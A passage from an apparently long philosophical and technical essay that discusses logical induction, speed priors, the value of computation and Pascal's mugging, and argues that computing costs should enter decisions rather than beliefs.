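This assumes that the checks don't share blind spots. Leonhard Euler and Jean d'Alembert had also calculated the turning of the Moon's orbit, and both got about half the observed rate because their approximations stopped too soon too. If there is a 1% chance that everyone's method contains the same flaw, repeating the calculation can't raise confidence in the result above 99%. But the remaining doubt comes from the method and doesn't necessarily grow with the number of steps, so a long calculation by a well-tested method can deserve more trust than a short one by a new method.

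### Predictions that nobody has worked out

So far the reasoner has had a derivation and doubted it, but often there is no derivation yet because the calculation is too long to finish. Ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't cover this situation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why with the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because a coin toss determined its input and we didn't see the coin. Or we might know that the output depends on the 87,653rd digit of π but not have calculated that digit. We could resolve the first uncertainty by looking at the coin and the second by thinking for long enough.

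The laws of probability allow uncertainty only about the coin. They require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, a Bayesian who considers a hypothesis written as a program must already know everything the program prints. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

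A reasoner without logical omniscience can still consider a slow hypothesis by guessing at its predictions. Suppose a quick hypothesis and a slow one start with equal credence. Nobody has run the slow one, so the reasoner treats 0 and 1 as equally likely under it for each digit. If 40 digits arrive and all match the quick hypothesis's predictions, the slow one loses 40 bits relative to the quick one. S_Kt would impose a penalty of about that size on a program that takes a trillion steps.

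If somebody then runs the slow program and its output matches all forty digits, both hypotheses fit the data perfectly and the reasoner should give them equal credence again. If even one digit is wrong, the slow hypothesis is ruled out. Under S_Kt, the 40-bit penalty would remain even after the reasoner had the slow program's predictions. Before anyone runs the program, the reasoner's temporary penalty is one bit per unexplained digit, however many steps the program needs, while the S_Kt penalty depends on the number of steps.

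Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. When Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right rate, physicists counted the old observations as strong evidence for the new theory. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a perfect Bayesian would never gain confidence in a theory this way, because it would have scored every possible theory against Mercury's orbit from the beginning.

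Difficulty of calculation can't be a general reason for disbelief, because a claim and its denial are equally hard to check. Someone who can't calculate a distant digit of π should give 10% credence to its being a 7 and 90% to its not being a 7. A rule that lowered credence in whatever takes long to calculate would lower both, and they would no longer add up to 100%. Not knowing the answer is a reason to use the frequency among similar cases, which may be high or low.

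### Hacking's possibilities and Good's changing probabilities

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a way to relax the requirement of logical omniscience. His paper, *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (reprinted as Hacking 2012), starts with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To follow the usual theory fully, this person would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

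Hacking proposes treating a statement as possible for a person if that person doesn't know it to be false. The laws of probability then apply to these personal possibilities. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can regard all ten values as possible, although nine of them are logically impossible. If they later find the digit, the other nine values stop being possible for them.

The traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who violates them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who hasn't, so only someone who knew every logical fact would be safe from every Dutch book. Hacking's approach suggests a fairer test, in which the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor.

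The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem in 1950, and later called credences that change through thinking alone "dynamic probabilities". In a chess position, the rules already determine whether White can force a win, so the logically correct credence is 0 or 1. But a player might reasonably start at 60%, notice a promising sacrifice and go up to 80%, then find the defence and drop to 30%, without observing anything new. If the position takes a long time to analyse, that is a reason to expect the credence to keep changing, but not a reason to expect it to rise rather than fall.

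These proposals allow a rational person to be uncertain about calculations, but they don't specify how uncertain to be. Someone who is 90% confident that the unknown digit is a 7 violates none of Hacking's rules, provided that their credences in the other values add up to 10%. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) set out to fill this gap. They ask how a reasoner should assign probabilities when a logical relationship is suspected but not yet proved.

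### Logical induction

Their method, logical induction, treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7. Each day a slow deductive process, such as a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs, adds to the list of proved theorems. Traders are simple computer programs that buy and sell shares based on past and present prices.

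A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy one share a day and, once the statement is proved, earn a sure profit of 50 cents on every further share. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor as a market that no trader working in polynomial time can exploit. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists by showing how to set each day's prices so that the traders, taken together, find nothing worth buying or selling.

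The axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute hypotheses about the world, so a market in these hypotheses cannot rely on proofs alone to value bets. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that if a prediction market paid only when somebody proved a statement, its prices would reflect whether the statement was provable. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares in every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. Statements that nobody can ever prove can therefore keep a price above zero, and over time the prices of a statement and its negation converge to a sum of 1.

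The method lets a reasoner form beliefs about calculations that are far too long to perform. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and its running time grows enormously with its input. Proving the statement that it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n may require running the program, which could take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, the statement's price will still be close to $1 by day n.

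This is because a trader could otherwise profit from the pattern. It could buy a share whenever the price was below 99 cents, wait however long it took for the proof to appear, collect the dollar and start again. If the price were below 99 cents infinitely often, the trader would make unlimited profits from a small initial stake. A longer proof only delays the profit, so the program's running time doesn't reduce the credence that the statement eventually gets.

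Predicting which of the three numbers the program prints may be much harder. Even then, the prices of the three answers add up to about $1 long before the program finishes. If no efficient method can find a further pattern, each answer's price settles at the frequency with which that answer occurs.

### Whether the time limit is a belief about the world

The definition of a logical inductor does limit running time, by requiring each trader to decide what to do on day n within a number of steps polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a stricter limit, such as n^2 steps, would produce a "dumber" inductor that runs faster. Such an inductor might overlook a pattern that takes n^3 steps to detect. But the limit applies only to the search for patterns, not to how much computation the world needs, so a slow program can still earn a high credence if its behaviour follows an easily recognized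 pattern.

The clearest evidence comes from the credences that a logical inductor approaches when it can go on thinking for ever. For any statement that the axioms don't refute, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final price is at least

C × 2^-K

where K is the length of the shortest program that writes out the statement, and C is a positive constant that is the same for all statements. Writing down the statement "the data follow program p" takes no longer if p is slow, so p's running time doesn't appear in the bound.

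A trader again enforces this kind of bound. Suppose it starts with $1 and buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell to zero, the trader would get an unlimited number of shares for its dollar. Nothing has refuted the statement, so every share might still pay out, and the trader would have exploited the market.

The final credences also give every string of data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that M gives it. S_Kt can't satisfy this condition, because its loss can exceed M's without limit. A logical inductor that started with a speed prior's penalties would thus eventually have to abandon them. Although the inductor has only finite computing power on any day, its credences tend towards a state in which slow hypotheses do no worse than under M, apart from a constant factor.

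The result is much less informative about what to believe today. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price is set to zero on the 23rd day, because a finite number of bad days can't give any trader unlimited profits. For the same reason, a reasoner could apply S_Kt's penalties for the first billion days and still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may take a very long time to apply, and that their method wastes computing power and doesn't choose which calculations to run.

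Logical induction is also subject to the limits on computable prediction. If one new digit of data arrives each day, the market's daily forecasts form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument gives a computable sequence that the market never learns to predict. The program that generates this sequence has to run the whole market to find each digit, so it is slower than the market. A reasoner could be nearly certain that this program was producing the data and still fail to predict the next digit, because the digit would arrive before the reasoner finished calculating it.

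## Charging for computation in decisions instead of beliefs

A reasoner who cannot finish a calculation in time still has to act. Decision theory can account for the resources a calculation uses when the reasoner chooses what to do, without changing the reasoner's credences. It treats running a program as an action that uses time and electricity but may lead to a better decision. The value of the computation is the expected improvement in the decision, before subtracting the value of the time and electricity. The reasoner should run the program when the value of the computation is greater than that of the time and electricity.

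*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson noted that one can choose calculations the same way one decides whether to pay for information. I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess programs. He later gave the name "Type II rationality" to maximizing expected utility after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses, which Type I rationality ignores. The economist Herbert Simon had called for a theory of this general kind in 1955. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace the perfect rationality of economic theory with behaviour that suits the information and computing capacity people actually have.

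### Whether to run the slow hypothesis

Suppose two hypotheses predict whether a river will flood tomorrow. H1 is a slow, detailed simulation with credence 0.9. H2 is a quick rule with credence 0.1, and its answer is yes. Nobody has run H1, so its answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct guess wins S dollars.

Without running H1, the probability of a flood is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the best guess is yes. If the reasoner runs H1 first, half the time it also predicts a flood, and guessing yes is certain to be right. The other half of the time it predicts no flood, and guessing no is right with probability 0.9. Running H1 therefore raises the average chance of a correct guess from 0.55 to 0.95. If running H1 costs $5, it is worth running when S exceeds $5 / 0.4 = $12.50.

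| Prize | Expected gain from guessing yes at once | Expected gain from running H1 first |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5.50 | $4.50 |
| $100 | $55 | $90 |
| $10,000 | $5,500 | $9,495 |

Now suppose that H1 takes a thousand times as many steps as H2, and the reasoner multiplies H1's weight by 1/1000, as the speed prior S_Kt would. After rescaling, H1 has a credence of 0.9%, and the probability of a flood is 99.6%. Running H1 is now worthless, because even if it predicts no flood, the reasoner will still be 99% confident in H2 and guess yes. So the reasoner never runs H1, however large the prize. A much milder penalty would have the same effect. H1's prediction can change the guess only if H1 is more credible than H2, so any factor below 1/9, a penalty of more than about 3.2 bits, makes running H1 pointless.

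The reasoner will also accept bad bets. A probability of 99.6% corresponds to odds of about 223 to 1 in favor of yes, so risking $200 to win $1 looks like a good deal. By the original credences, this bet loses $89 on average. The reasoner could run H1 before betting, but by the penalized credences, running it would be worth only 40 cents.

The example assumes that 0.9 already reflects everything that bears on whether H1 is true. If Schmidhuber is right that slow worlds are rare, and the reasoner has not yet allowed for that, 0.9% may be the correct credence and the bet may be a good one. But saving computing costs is no reason to adopt the penalty, because the penalty saves at most $5 and the loss it causes grows with the stakes.

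### When to stop calculating

Many calculations come in stages, and the reasoner has to decide after each one whether to continue. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of such choices, known as rational metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates the theory as a series of decisions. At each point, the reasoner can either do another calculation, which carries a penalty, or stop and take the action that looks best given its current beliefs. The best policy is to stop when no calculation would bring enough benefit to outweigh its penalty, counting the benefit of any later calculations it would lead to.

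Those later calculations are especially important for slow programs. A common shortcut is to look only one step ahead. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) describes one such rule, which is to continue if the expected improvement from another unit of work exceeds its cost. Suppose H1 runs in five stages that cost $1 each, and it gives no answer until the last. The first stage is useless by itself, so someone who follows the one-step rule never begins, even for a prize of a million dollars. Hay and colleagues prove that the shortcut can stop too early but never continues when the best policy would stop.

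They also prove that the best policy performs, on average, at most as many calculations as the value of knowing the answer for certain divided by the cost of each calculation. With a prize of $100, certainty about the flood is worth $45, so if each calculation costs $5, the average is at most nine. An unlucky reasoner may do more, because if the results so far cancel out, the next calculation is as useful as the first one was, and the money already spent makes no difference. It can therefore be rational to end up spending more on a decision than the decision was worth.

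The same approach covers the search for new hypotheses. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), the action that takes extra computation makes a new family of hypotheses available, and its benefits accumulate over all the remaining rounds. The same search can therefore be worthwhile early on but not near the end, even though the hypotheses it would uncover are equally likely to be true at both times.

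### Keeping the cost out of the probabilities

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) imagine a player who sees a random odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and giving up earns $1. Traditional game theory deducts nothing from the payoff for computation, so in that theory the best strategy is always to work out the answer.

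Suppose the number has 1,000 binary digits. About one in 350 odd numbers of that size is prime, so the player can be 99.7% confident, without calculating anything, that this one is not prime. Answering "not prime" would still lose 89 cents on average, because the rare mistake is so expensive. A player without a computer should take the dollar. The difficulty of the calculation affects what the player should do but leaves the player's credence at 99.7%.

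*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives a general model of such decisions. A person chooses a program to make the decision. In each possible state of the world, the utility depends on both the program's answer and the computation it uses. The program's expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each state. The probabilities include the person's uncertainty about how long the program will take and whether its answer will be right. The penalty for computation appears only in the utility.

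The model explains why people pay for help with calculations. Suppose a safe holds a secret number worth $1 million. Its combination has 40 binary digits, and there is time to try about a million combinations. The chance of success is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents. Learning the first 20 digits does not change anyone's credences about the secret number, but it makes success certain, so it is worth almost $1 million. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) applies the same reasoning to buying a more powerful computer and to learning a better algorithm.

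### The price of computing time

The right charge for time depends on the situation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, discuss a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. They also compare decision procedures that differ in speed and quality of results. The table uses three procedures from one of their examples, and each entry under a time limit or charge is the procedure's expected score.

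| Running time | Quality | Deadline after 6 seconds | Charge of 0.05 per second | Deadline at a random moment within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Under a fixed deadline, running time makes no difference unless the procedure misses the deadline, in which case it is useless. If each second carries a fixed penalty, the total penalty grows in proportion to running time. When the deadline is random, the procedure's quality is weighted by the probability that it finishes in time.

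S_Kt's penalty of one bit per doubling of computation time fits the special case in which the chance that the reasoner's deadline has not arrived after t steps is 1/t. A procedure of quality q that takes t steps then has expected value q/t, and ranking procedures by q/t is the same as ranking them by log q − log t. This is Schmidhuber's rule for a machine that might stop, applied to the reasoner's own deadline. A reasoner in this position has good reason to use the logarithmic penalty, but should drop it if the deadline is cancelled, even though the reasoner has learned nothing new about the hypotheses.

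### When a cost and a prior agree

Someone who needs a single model to work with might choose the program p with the highest score on this formula:

score = log P(data given p) − |p| − λ log t

The first term measures how well the program fits the data, the second is minus its length, and the third is minus λ times the logarithm of its running time. A prior proportional to 2^-|p| / t^λ gives the same ranking after updating on the data, because taking logarithms turns the product of prior and likelihood into a sum. With λ = 1, the prior's weights are those of S_Kt. So when picking one model, it makes no difference whether the last term is treated as a penalty on the choice or as part of the prior.

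*An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) takes this correspondence further by showing that a few requirements on utility force a strict mapping between probabilities and utilities, in which more desirable events are more probable. But these probabilities describe how a system behaves and need not be anyone's degrees of belief about the world outside it.

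Whether a time penalty applies to decisions or to beliefs affects how someone should bet. If the earlier programs A (shorter but slow) and B (longer but quick) both fit the data perfectly and λ = 1, B has the better score. Someone whose credences follow the Solomonoff prior M might reasonably use B because A takes too long to run. If they then learned that the programs disagreed about the next digit, they should still think A about a million times as likely to be right. Someone who had put the time penalty into their prior would favour B by a thousand to one.

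The right value of λ also depends on whether it represents a cost or part of a prior. As a cost, λ is an exchange rate between accuracy and time, so it should fall when electricity gets cheaper and rise when less is at stake. In a prior, λ should not depend on the price of electricity or the stakes. The size of the penalty also differs when someone uses a model repeatedly. A thousand forecasts use a thousand times as much electricity as one, but multiplying the total running time by a thousand adds only about 10λ to the penalty in the formula.

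### Trying cheap programs first

Running time can also determine the order in which someone examines hypotheses. Suppose you have lost your keys. There is a 60% chance that they are in the car, which takes 30 minutes to check, and a 10% chance that they are in your coat pocket, which takes 10 seconds. You will spend an average of about 27 minutes on these two places if you try the pocket first, compared with 30 if you try the car first. So it is better to start with the pocket, even though the keys are probably not there.

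The general rule is to start with the place that has the highest ratio of probability to checking time. Suppose there are two places, with probabilities p1 and p2 and checking times c1 and c2. Starting with the first takes c1 + (1 − p1) × c2 on average, and starting with the second takes c2 + (1 − p2) × c1. The first total is smaller exactly when p1/c1 is larger than p2/c2.

For someone whose credences follow M, a program's probability is proportional to 2^-|p|, and trying it takes time t. Dividing 2^-|p| by t gives the weight that S_Kt assigns to the program, so S_Kt lists programs in the order that a believer in M should try them. That order is not a ranking of credences, because a program can come before a more probable one if it runs faster. Similarly, you might look for your keys in your pocket first because it is quick to check, even if they are probably somewhere else.

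A searcher usually doesn't know in advance how long each program will run. Levin's search procedure, the basis of FAST, therefore gives shorter programs more time. It takes at most about 2^|p| × t steps, where |p| is the length of a program that solves the problem and t is that program's running time. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, includes the time needed to check the solution in t. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* presents a method that avoids the factor of 2^|p| by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast. On large enough inputs, this method is about five times slower than the fastest program with such a proof. Neither method requires the searcher to judge which programs are likely.

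Russell and Subramanian deal with unknown deadlines in a similar way. Their universal program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one unit of time, then the best for two units, then four, then eight, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well at every moment as a program designed for the actual deadline. One doubling of speed makes up for the time spent on earlier rounds, and the other for deadlines that fall between powers of two.

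Levin's procedure stops at the first solution that passes a check. This is fine for opening a lock, where any working combination will do, but programs that fit the past equally well can disagree about the future. A reasoner who stopped at the first program that fitted the data, and trusted its forecast completely, would be using the order of search to decide what to believe. Schmidhuber deliberately does something close to this in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, where he argues that under S_Fast the best prediction is the continuation that gives the whole sequence the lowest Levin complexity. Someone who doesn't share his view of how the world is computed should, after finding B, still leave room in the forecast for slower programs such as A, which the search has not yet reached.

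### Huge payoffs at tiny probabilities

Charging for computation only in decisions causes a problem when the stakes have no limit. In the flood example, running H1 is worthwhile once the prize exceeds $12.50. By the same rule, a large enough prize justifies almost any calculation about any hypothesis with a credence above zero.

Yudkowsky's essay *Pascal's Mugging* gives the best-known version of the problem. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless paid five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. The number in the threat is far larger, yet a short program can compute it. If a program for the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, M gives it a weight of about 10^-301. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by 10^-301 hardly reduces it, so someone who maximizes the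 expected number of lives saved must take the threat seriously.

The problem does not depend on the details of the story. De Blanc (2007) proves in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that expected utility has no definite value if utility grows without limit in a computable way and the prior gives every hypothesis at least some positive weight computable from its program. The largest outputs of short programs grow faster than any computable function, so the payoffs grow faster than the weights shrink, and infinitely many hypotheses each contribute a term of absolute value at least 1 to the sum.

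A speed prior violates the second condition, because running times also grow faster than any computable function. Suppose the size of a payoff, good or bad, is at most c times the program's running time t. Under S_Kt, the program contributes at most c × t × 2^-|p|/t, or c × 2^-|p|, to expected utility. These contributions total at most c by the Kraft inequality. Rescaling the weights after seeing data multiplies this limit by a fixed factor, so it remains finite.

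The condition is plausible if the payoff is a number of simulated people, because simulating each person takes at least one step. Under this condition, a stranger with a 1,000-bit story can put at most about 10^-301 lives at risk on average, before rescaling, no matter how many lives they claim are at stake.

But the protection fails if payoffs grow faster than running time. A program can print a 1 followed by n zeros in about n steps. If someone cares about the number itself, perhaps because it is their bank balance, the payoff is 10^n and the time penalty only divides it by about n. Even if payoffs grow only as the square of the running time, a program p that runs for t steps contributes t × 2^-|p|, which has no upper limit. Dividing the weights by t^2 would solve that case, but a person with faster-growing payoffs would need a larger penalty. The probability people should assign to slow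 worlds would then depend on what they want.

Yudkowsky considers a penalty on time and memory and responds, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" A later essay, *Pascal's Muggle*, warns against penalties so large that no evidence can overcome them. Anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results can come to believe in a sequence that had a prior probability of one in a million. Ordinary observation can therefore overcome a penalty of 20 bits within minutes. Under S_Kt, however, the penalty for 3^^^^3 steps is the logarithm of that number, which is still far more bits than anyone could observe in the lifetime of the universe. Someone with this prior would keep disbelieving the stranger no matter what miracles the stranger performed.

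Changing the utilities can also solve the problem. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) suggests that the simplest approach may be a bounded utility function, which never rises above some fixed limit. The stranger's threat then matters no more than that limit multiplied by the threat's tiny probability, and the reasoner can keep M.

Bounded utility also has unattractive consequences. Suppose the value of a civilization with N people is 1 − e^(−N/10^10). With a trillion people, this value is very close to its limit of 1, and losing half of them would reduce it by only about 2 × 10^-22. Someone with these values would sacrifice 500 billion people to remove a one-in-a-billion-trillion chance of extinction. This is a serious objection to the utility function, but it concerns how much lives matter, which is also the source of the original difficulty. A time penalty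 in the prior avoids that difficulty only for some utility functions, and does so by changing beliefs about which worlds are likely.

### Whether a bounded reasoner has credences to protect

The flood example assumes that the reasoner has a credence of 0.9 in H1 and knows how much computation running it would take and how much it would help. A defender of time penalties can reply that working out these figures also takes computation. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this about their own model. Estimating the probability that a program will finish within 10,000 steps may itself take a lot of computation, and a player might have no such probability, or only a very coarse one. If a bounded reasoner's only credences are the ones its methods produce, advice to leave its credences alone gives it no guidance.

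Deciding which calculations to do also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian criticize Type II rationality, arguing that finding the best sequence of calculations is often harder than solving the original problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) proposes a more accurate measure of a calculation's value by taking later calculations into account, but notes that the extra computation limits its practical use. Nobody can work out the best amount of time to spend on every calculation before starting it, because working that out is itself a calculation, which leads to an infinite regress.

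Russell and Subramanian's alternative, bounded optimality, avoids this regress by evaluating a whole program from the outside. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better on average in the environments it might face. Such a program doesn't have to calculate the value of a computation or contain credences. It might consist of rules of thumb, or it might weight hypotheses by 2^-|p|/t because that works well on its machine. In the latter case, the program would have no separate beliefs for the time penalty to distort.

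This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every reasoner must store credences and costs separately, but bounded optimality still depends on the distinction between them. Russell and Subramanian score a program by its average performance across environments, weighted by the probability of each environment. Answering slowly lowers a program's performance, but the definition does not lower an environment's probability because it takes long to simulate. A designer who lowered it for that reason would be choosing the program that scores best under probabilities they don't believe.

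A bounded reasoner can also discover the mistake in the flood example with little computation. Suppose it faces many questions of the same kind and is 99.6% confident in the quick rule's answer each time. If the slow hypotheses are right nine times in ten, the quick answers will be correct only about 55% of the time. The reasoner can find this out by counting how often the quick answers are correct, without running any slow programs. Traders in a logical inductor would profit from the same gap between confidence and accuracy. The better forecast of 0.55 also takes little computation, since it requires only a rough estimate of how often quick rules fail and an even split between yes and no when they do.

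The effort of thinking can still affect beliefs by limiting how much evidence people consider. Halpern and Pass describe two people who start with slightly different opinions on whether a defendant is guilty and receive the same evidence in the same order. Considering evidence takes effort, so each person stops once they are confident enough. If the early evidence favours innocence and the later evidence favours guilt even more strongly, one may stop early and conclude that the defendant is innocent, while the other continues and concludes that the defendant is guilty. Each person updates on the evidence they considered, without judging any hypothesis less likely because it was hard to calculate.

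The reply is most convincing when a reasoner has no track record to consult, cannot run the slow hypothesis and does not know how often quick rules fail. Discounting slow hypotheses might then be as good as any policy the reasoner has the computing power to follow. How well the policy works would still depend on how often the slow hypotheses turn out to be right.
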